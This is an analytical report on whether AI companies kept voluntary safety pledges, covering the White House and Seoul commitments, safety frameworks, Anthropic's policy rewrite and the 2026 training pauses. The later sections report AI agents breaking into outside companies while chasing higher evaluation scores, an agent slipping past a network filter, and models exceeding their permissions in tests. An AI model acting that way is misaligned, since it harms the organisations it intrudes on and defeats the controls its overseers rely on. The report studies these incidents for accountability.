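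| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

In the study, companies did better on publishing reports than on guarding model weights, as we would expect if they mainly keep promises that outsiders can check. But the researchers counted only public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish reports but not their security arrangements, so the study was bound to make them look worse on security.

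It is fairer to compare the different parts of the promise to publish reports, because outsiders can check equally easily whether a report includes each one. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five reported the safety evaluations they had run, and only five gave the results of adversarial testing. Companies mostly kept the part of the promise that helped them sell the product. Some of those that left out this safety information may have had no duty to report, since the July 2023 wording covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, and the researchers scored each company's flagship model regardless.

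### One indicator, from the text to the score

The White House text calls for "a robust insider threat detection program", which would help a company notice an employee trying to steal model weights. Wang and colleagues awarded this point only if the company had indicated in a public document that it had such a programme for its AI models.

Only two of the sixteen companies got the point. Anthropic got it because its scaling policy mentions an insider risk programme. Palantir had published no evidence but got it automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it didn't develop frontier models. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other businesses, but it failed because it hadn't clearly said that it protected its own AI systems this way. The researchers found no evidence from OpenAI, and none from Amazon that was specific to its Nova models.

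Palantir's automatic points also seem to explain why the study contains two averages for model-weight security. The abstract gives 17%, while the body of the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 gives 22.9%. With three security indicators and 16 companies, the maximum is 48 points. The companies get 11 points (22.9%) if Palantir's three automatic points count and 8 (16.7%) if they don't. The higher figure matches the published item scores, but the lower one better describes what companies had shown, since Palantir hadn't shown anything.

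### Silence counts as failure

OpenAI and Amazon may well watch for thieves among their staff, since they own some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world, but they have good reasons not to explain in public how they guard them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their method can't distinguish a company that broke a promise from one that kept it without saying so publicly. They used only documents that the companies had published themselves, and left out press reports and leaks. A company's score therefore depends on what it chooses to publish, so one with excellent security can fail and one with poor security can pass.

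Promises that don't apply to a company raise its score. Eight of the 16 companies had no flagship models that produced images or audio, so each automatically got all four watermarking points. Palantir also got three automatic points for security, which brings the total to 35 of the 256 points that all the companies earned. Without these items, the average falls to just under 50%, and Palantir loses half of its points.

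The researchers were also generous when a company's record on an item was mixed. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. They were strict on other items. OpenAI didn't get the point for helping citizens understand AI, even though it and Microsoft had put $2 million into a fund for AI education, because the fund was described as covering the technology's capabilities and not its nature, limitations or impact. It is hard to say whether better information would raise or lower the average.

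Companies have rated their own compliance more generously. Meta claimed it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave credit for information sharing only when a company shared something beyond what it had published. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers about their progress, and six replied. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence that they were sharing information or making it easier for outsiders to report flaws.

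To address these problems, the study recommends that commitments be precise, tailored to each company and open to public checking. The White House had already begun tailoring commitments in 2024, when it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties in a pledge against image-based sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues praise the page where Anthropic matches its actions to its commitments, though they add that the page doesn't prove Anthropic has met those commitments.

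### Would they have done it anyway?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Without the automatic points, the gap widens to about 68% versus 38%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off date, so the two extra months are unlikely to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

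This is a selection effect, and the top of the ranking supports it. The six highest-scoring companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The only other July signer was Inflection, a much smaller company, which scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI in the September group. Inflection's score is hard to interpret because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Still, the ranking follows the companies' resources and existing interest in frontier safety more closely than when they signed.

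Companies also got credit for some work they had done before signing. OpenAI got a point for its bug bounty programme, which it launched in April 2023, three months before it signed. But four of the July signers founded the Frontier Model Forum within days of promising to establish or join such a body. They may have planned it already, but they could have acted sooner because of the promise.

To separate the effect of signing from the selection effect, researchers would need to score signers and similar non-signers before and after July 2023. Suppose the signers' average score rose from 45% to 69%, while the non-signers' rose from 30% to 45%. The signers improved by 24 points, but the non-signers improved by 15 without signing, so the estimated effect of signing is 9 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It depends on the assumption that both groups would have improved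 by the same number of points if nobody had signed.

That assumption would be shaky here because the signers included most of the leading companies, leaving few similar ones to compare them with. A non-signer might also copy what the signers did, which would hide part of the effect of signing. Researchers could still try the comparison, because many of the companies' old model reports and policies remain online or in web archives. Wang and colleagues scored only signers, at a single date.

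### Who published a safety framework

The first promise at Seoul, to publish a safety framework, is much easier to check because a company either has published one or hasn't. The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. By then, ten of the twenty signers had published a framework and xAI had published a draft.

| Record on the promise to publish | Signers | Number |
|---|---|---|
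| Finished framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 10 |
| Finished framework after the deadline | Nvidia, xAI | 2 |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

The total of twelve comes from the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Its earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, reports that IBM summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a framework about AI that runs on its devices.

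xAI's draft applied only to future models that it wasn't yet developing. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months and then missed its own deadline in May 2025. The Midas Project, which follows the signers' progress on a website called Seoul Tracker, drew attention to the missed date. xAI published the final version that August, six months after the summit. Even then, as METR quotes it, the framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

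None of the three Chinese signers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found none from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, or from Mistral. Mistral has signed the EU code, so it may have given a framework to the AI Office privately, but it promised in Seoul to publish one.

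In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments, described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They pledged to assess models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also includes better assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Chinese regulations already require a security assessment before a company offers many kinds of AI service to the public, but these regulations deal mostly with content and ordinary security and much less with catastrophic risks.

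A Chinese company can therefore test its models a good deal without publishing a framework. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek tested its models for cyberattack skills and the ability to copy themselves, but DeepSeek didn't publish the results. The most detailed Chinese framework they describe comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit that never signed at Seoul, working with the social enterprise Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, which is very close to what the three Chinese signers promised. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such policies compulsory.

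The Seoul record is better evidence than the White House scores that signing can change what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the promise can't have prompted those. The other nine companies published theirs afterward. Five of them, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in the first ten days or so of February 2025, just before the deadline, which very likely affected the timing. California hadn't yet passed SB 53, but the EU was already drafting its code of practice, so some of these companies would probably have needed a similar document within a year or two. That doesn't explain why five of them finished in the same few days.

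### What the frameworks contain

Besides publishing a document, the companies that signed in Seoul promised to set risk thresholds and to stop development and release if risks stayed above them.

METR looked for these elements in the twelve frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine contain conditions for stopping a release, and eight contain conditions for stopping development. The companies differ from one element to the next. Amazon and xAI, for example, say when they would stop a release but not when they would stop development, while Nvidia does the reverse. Cohere's framework has neither condition and deals mainly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Six of the twenty signers appear on all three of METR's lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

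Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, applied a much harder test to the same twelve frameworks. Anthropic scored highest on their 65 criteria, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

The gap was largest for governance, where the best practices combined would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%. Anthropic described in some detail a senior person responsible for risk, but most companies scored zero on this, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The Seoul signers had promised to assign roles, responsibilities and resources for carrying out their frameworks. Naming a risk officer doesn't require scientific progress, so the usual excuse that AI safety is a young field is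 weaker here than for measuring the risk of a pandemic. Some companies might have appointed somebody without mentioning it in their framework.

Most of the companies did poorly at looking for unknown risks. They planned to test for a list of familiar dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but said little about how they would notice others. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors. If one company releases a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds little to the danger, so every company's standard can fall without any company formally lowering it.

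Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification. The Seoul text requires signers to explain such changes, so a company that gives no reason has a weak claim to have kept its promise, even if it published the new version on its website.

### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. The institute collected public evidence and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, and each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers and averaged them.

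| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Signed at Seoul? | Published framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes, as Google | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
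| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No |

One passage of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score falls just short of the 2.3 needed for that grade.

The seven signers average 1.45 and the two non-signers 0.67, but this gap is weak evidence in favour of signing. The three highest scorers are the companies that had frameworks before Seoul, and without them the signers' average falls to 0.80. Two non-signers, both Chinese, are too few for a proper comparison. The comparison is also partly circular, because signing the Seoul commitments is one of the 37 indicators. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies without frameworks got some credit just for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

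Most importantly, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor is less careful, and Google DeepMind has in effect removed the pause commitments that appeared in earlier versions of its framework. The index gives less detail about Meta.

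These four were among the six companies whose frameworks had all three elements in METR's comparison. The other two, G42 and Microsoft, aren't in the index. None of the four has necessarily broken the Seoul promise, since a breach would require a model whose risks the company couldn't keep below its threshold. But the promise made no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. If a company's framework does, the company could follow it and still break the Seoul promise.

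The index's findings on frameworks aren't fully independent of those of Stelling and colleagues, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Secrecy also limits the index, as it did the White House study. The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, and it doesn't grade how well they protect model weights because they disclose so little about it.

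Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* objected to the graders. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and the panel includes several people who share its concerns, among them Stuart Russell, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement. Another member, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which helped organise Pacing the Frontier soon after the index came out. The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's views. One is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, so a company that disagrees can lose marks for its opinion.

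A different panel might well have given higher grades, especially for existential safety, where no company scored above a D+. This matters less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said more than half of them had answered, compared with little or no interest at the beginning. But answering a survey is a small step, and xAI, which had answered before, didn't this time.

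Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can build in the safety controls they need. It also said it was risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else. This is a fair answer to some of the indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised at Seoul. Meta made the same promise and published its framework in February 2025, when it was still releasing the weights of its best models.

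## Have pledges changed decisions to release or pause?

A company can publish a safety framework and still release every model on schedule. A pledge changed a decision only if the company would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the pledge, so researchers have to infer it from other evidence.

A company's stated reason for a decision is the easiest evidence to find. If a company says it delayed a model because its framework required more tests, that is some evidence that the pledge mattered, although companies may prefer to credit their principles for a delay that had a more ordinary cause. An account from someone who was in the meetings is better evidence, especially if it shows that managers wanted to launch and the pledge hindered them. Researchers can also compare the company's conduct with that of a rival that made no pledge,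 or with its own conduct before it made one.

A pledge to test a model before release can change the model even if it doesn't change the release date. Suppose Example AI finishes a model on 1 March and releases it on 15 March, after two weeks of promised tests. If its engineers needed those two weeks to repair the billing system anyway, the promise didn't affect the date. It may still have affected the model, if the tests exposed a fault that the engineers then fixed.

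The public cases are also a skewed sample. A watchdog can spot a missing safety report, but a company that delays a launch by a week to finish one seldom announces it. The disputes below therefore probably make pledges look somewhat weaker than they are.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that this appeared to break Google's promises to the US government and to international bodies, including the Seoul commitments.

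About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page card that one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report seems to have followed in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers complained to Demis Hassabis in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter organised by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. The letter has since gained three more names. The lawmakers relied mainly on the eighth paragraph of the Seoul commitments, under which a company discloses how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. Google had refused to tell journalists whether this model had been tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The lawmakers also argued that a company has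 deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it, even if the company labels it "experimental", as Google had.

Google DeepMind told Nolan that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, but it didn't say when. Google had separately told Time that it shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release. If so, Google's reply was true but didn't address the more serious complaint, because a test after the release can't affect the decision to release. The Seoul signers promised to assess risks before deployment but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google could argue that its own tests were enough.

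The critics have a good case on disclosure. Under the Seoul text, companies are supposed to explain any government involvement, but Google took about five months to say publicly that the institute had been involved. Their case on the late report is weaker, because neither the Seoul text nor the White House commitments set a deadline for publishing one. The lawmakers asked Google to define "deployment" and to set a timetable for future reports, which suggests that the commitments settled neither point.

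Nothing public suggests that Google considered delaying the model's release until the report was ready. Press criticism in April may have led Google to publish the six-page model card sooner. The lawmakers' letter could not have prompted the longer report, which came out two months before it. Google had already said in May that it would publish a longer report with the final version of the model.

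That spring, Nolan found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's. OpenAI made GPT-4.1 available to customers but declined to publish a safety report for it, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That argument is consistent with the wording of the July 2023 White House commitments, which cover only models more powerful than the industry's best.

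### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework commits the company to running new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

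The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to release. The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published its model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

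Her suspicion is based on timing. A model can also score higher on reasoning puzzles by working on them for longer, so the jump doesn't prove that Google had replaced the underlying model. But Google's first answer is inadequate even if it was accurate, because the clause depends on how much performance improved, and a gain of 53 percentage points is material by any ordinary standard, at least on that test.

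Google's second answer is better because the quoted clause calls for evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. If Google ran additional evaluations before the launch, it may have kept the promise. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework prompted those evaluations or whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI made a promise that was much easier to check. In August 2025 it published a framework with a numerical limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will assert things it otherwise treats as false. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

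xAI's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with such a model, because people use it as an agent that takes actions on a computer. An agent that falsely reports having fixed a security flaw could do more damage than a chatbot that lies about a historical date.

xAI's argument has some merit, because a question-and-answer test may be a poor guide to how a coding tool behaves. But xAI must have been close to finishing the model when it published the framework, and it could have written an exemption for coding models then. Claiming the exemption afterwards left readers unsure which other models are exempt.

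xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, whose result Gallagher puts just below the limit, at 49%. Perhaps xAI worked on the model until it passed, in which case the limit changed what the company released. Or the model may have passed by luck. Even in the first case, training a model to do well on one published test can lower its score without making it much more honest elsewhere.

In these disputes, Google and xAI each argued that it had complied with its promise or that the promise didn't cover the model in question. OpenAI did the same over GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies that can interpret their own pledges have little need to renounce them to launch a model.

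### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic openly rewrote its promise. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted of what Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. The third level, ASL-3, was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons.

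In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those weren't good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It also promised to monitor models still in training. If one became as capable as a model that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was in place. The company expected that it would rarely need the stronger measures.

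Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The most demanding requirements are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will still delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
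- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its safeguards match theirs.

Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind. Commercial pressure to continue would be strongest then, so a promise to pause would have mattered most in that situation.

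The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not "hard commitments". In April, after readers questioned the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, a freedom every AI company has, including those that have never signed anything.

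### The argument from competition

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member also favoured a more flexible approach over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

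The policy expands on Kaplan's argument. Anthropic writes that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the public less safe than if nobody had paused. This argument assumes that a careful company makes the frontier safer by staying there. That may be true, but Anthropic has an interest in believing it because it is at the frontier.

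Anthropic admitted that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose. It had other reasons to expect that the promise would be hard to keep. It had hoped that governments would step in before models became capable enough to require the hardest safeguards, but they had moved slowly. It also cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it had such security might have to pause for years.

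### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published his own explanation the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He says that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that the views are his own. His account is unusually useful because he describes how the promise affected decisions inside the company.

Karnofsky was worried about two thresholds that Anthropic's models hadn't reached. One was for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other was for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. Staff generally understood the old policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed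 attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

Declaring that a model had crossed either line could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and Karnofsky could see little benefit to the public. He says there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and he also felt pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

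This kind of pressure can affect decisions without anybody lying, because the tests leave so much to judgment. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a lower threshold, for fully automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. If an evaluator is 50% sure that a model has crossed a line, and saying so would stop the company for two years, she'll naturally ask for another round of tests first.

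*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the same incentive and warns that it could give a misleading picture of the risk. This is a problem for people who want promises to be as strict as possible, because a promise that imposes a huge penalty for bad test results gives the company a reason not to find any, at least while it does its own testing. An outside evaluator with nothing to lose from a pause wouldn't have that reason.

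Karnofsky expects Anthropic to be more honest in its new risk reports because an unwelcome finding will no longer have such drastic consequences for the company. He is probably right, but this also means that Anthropic can publish a frank report about a dangerous model and carry on.

He gives another reason for not pausing alone, which he calls the "grey zone". Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if the company had paused because of such inconclusive evidence, other developers and politicians would have thought it was raising a false alarm.

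### Did Anthropic break its word?

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it. Another said that people had chosen their careers partly because of that promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments the company abandoned include a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

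Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. He guesses there's some truth in the claims about what staff said, but he has seen few specifics about who promised what. He also points out that the policy always allowed revisions and included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

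METR's original proposal for such policies suggested an escape clause of this kind, which would let a company carry on if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic changed its policy before it had to make any such statement. Karnofsky considered waiting but decided against it, partly because he expected that nobody would react and that other companies would learn how easily they could discard such commitments.

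Anthropic doesn't seem to have broken its promise to pause under the policy's own terms, because it removed the promise before a model triggered it. One commenter objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky had already addressed this in his post, writing that "anytime" was hardly accurate because he had started pushing for the revision in February 2025 and it had taken a great deal of effort. The promise was therefore hard to remove, but a determined executive with a good argument could remove it in a year.

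### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky also gives the best evidence that a pledge has changed what a company releases. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) better than they would have without something very much like the policy. The improvement is limited to certain dangerous uses, mainly chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for such material, largely because the policy created pressure to stop jailbreaks.

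Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into its products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners who sell Anthropic's models to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal that the leadership supported. When someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public update.

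Karnofsky has a stake in this account. He had recommended that Anthropic drop its threat to pause, and Anthropic could do so without losing much if the policy worked by setting public goals rather than by threatening a pause. But he also includes doubts that someone who only wanted to advertise the policy would have left out. He says he is uncertain whether the work on jailbreaks was worth all the effort, and he thinks the policy may have led Anthropic to neglect duller security work.

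Anthropic makes similar claims for the policy, and adds that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost. That cost probably explains much of why the company kept this part of its promise but dropped the part that might have stopped it from training new models.

Anthropic had already eased some smaller requirements when they became inconvenient. In 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, admitted this publicly, and extended the interval to six months. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal the model weights, and that dangerous users were more likely to gain access through a jailbreak. Both changes may have been sensible, but outsiders learn less from a company's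 compliance if it can adjust the standard just before it has to meet it.

Sceptics can therefore cite Anthropic as a company with a sincere interest in safety that gave up its most demanding promise and blamed competition. Defenders can cite the same company for building safeguards it would otherwise have neglected. These claims are compatible because they concern different decisions. The policy changed how Anthropic released its models, but Anthropic dropped the promise to stop before anyone could see whether it would work. Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that he doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

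### The pauses of 2026

Five months after he wrote that, OpenAI paused some of its training because of the Hugging Face hack. Altman called the hack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios. OpenAI's agents had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

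During the same weeks, OpenAI was deciding what to do with GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. Reuters reported that on 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities.

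The next pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition it judges for itself.

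Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions.

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations, and those incidents very likely explain the pause.

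| What the company held back | When | Reported reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Until late August 2026 | The break-in at Hugging Face | Incident |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities | From September | A Critical rating for cybersecurity | The company's own framework |
| OpenAI: other training and tool use by its most capable models | From late September | Agents that got around restrictions or probed outside sites | Incident |
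| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | The model exceeded its permissions in tests | Internal test |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | Probably the break-ins at three organisations | Incident |

No signed statement appears among these reported reasons. Signatures may still have had some influence, since an executive may not mention everything that affected a decision. But OpenAI would almost certainly have stopped some of its agents in July even if it had never signed a pledge, because its software had been attacking other companies. If it hadn't stopped them, the company could expect lawsuits, angry customers and questions from the government.

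The limits on Astra are the best candidate for a case in which a pledge changed a release. OpenAI had written down in advance which capabilities it considered critical, found that the model had them, and restricted its release, which is roughly what the Seoul signers had promised to do. But OpenAI published its framework before the Seoul summit, and California law has required the company to follow it since January 2026, so it is hard to attribute any of the decision to the Seoul signature. As with Anthropic's policy, the framework also seems to have led the company to add safeguards to a model that it still released.

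Meta is a rough comparison because it never endorsed Pacing the Frontier, and Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down. Yet ETV Bharat reported that he also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can evidently hold back a model it is worried about without publicly favouring pacing. But Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, which may have influenced the delay.

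The companies that made these decisions could also reverse them. In November, California's attorney general asked a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. If he wins, OpenAI may have to keep some restrictions that it would later prefer to lift.

### New models after Pacing the Frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing stronger models after they endorsed Pacing the Frontier at the end of July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

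These releases broke no promise, because neither the letter nor the endorsements committed the companies to slow down. The companies could argue that the releases illustrate the letter's point about competition, since each would have lost customers to the other by waiting. A critic could still reasonably call the releases inconsistent with the companies' warnings.

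## Have pledges changed where the money goes?

A company that gives chips to its safety researchers can't use the same chips to train or sell its next model. Most of the texts AI companies have signed don't mention this trade-off. In July 2023, OpenAI made the one prominent safety promise that specified a quantity of resources.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the first White House commitments, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", meaning the processing power of its chips.

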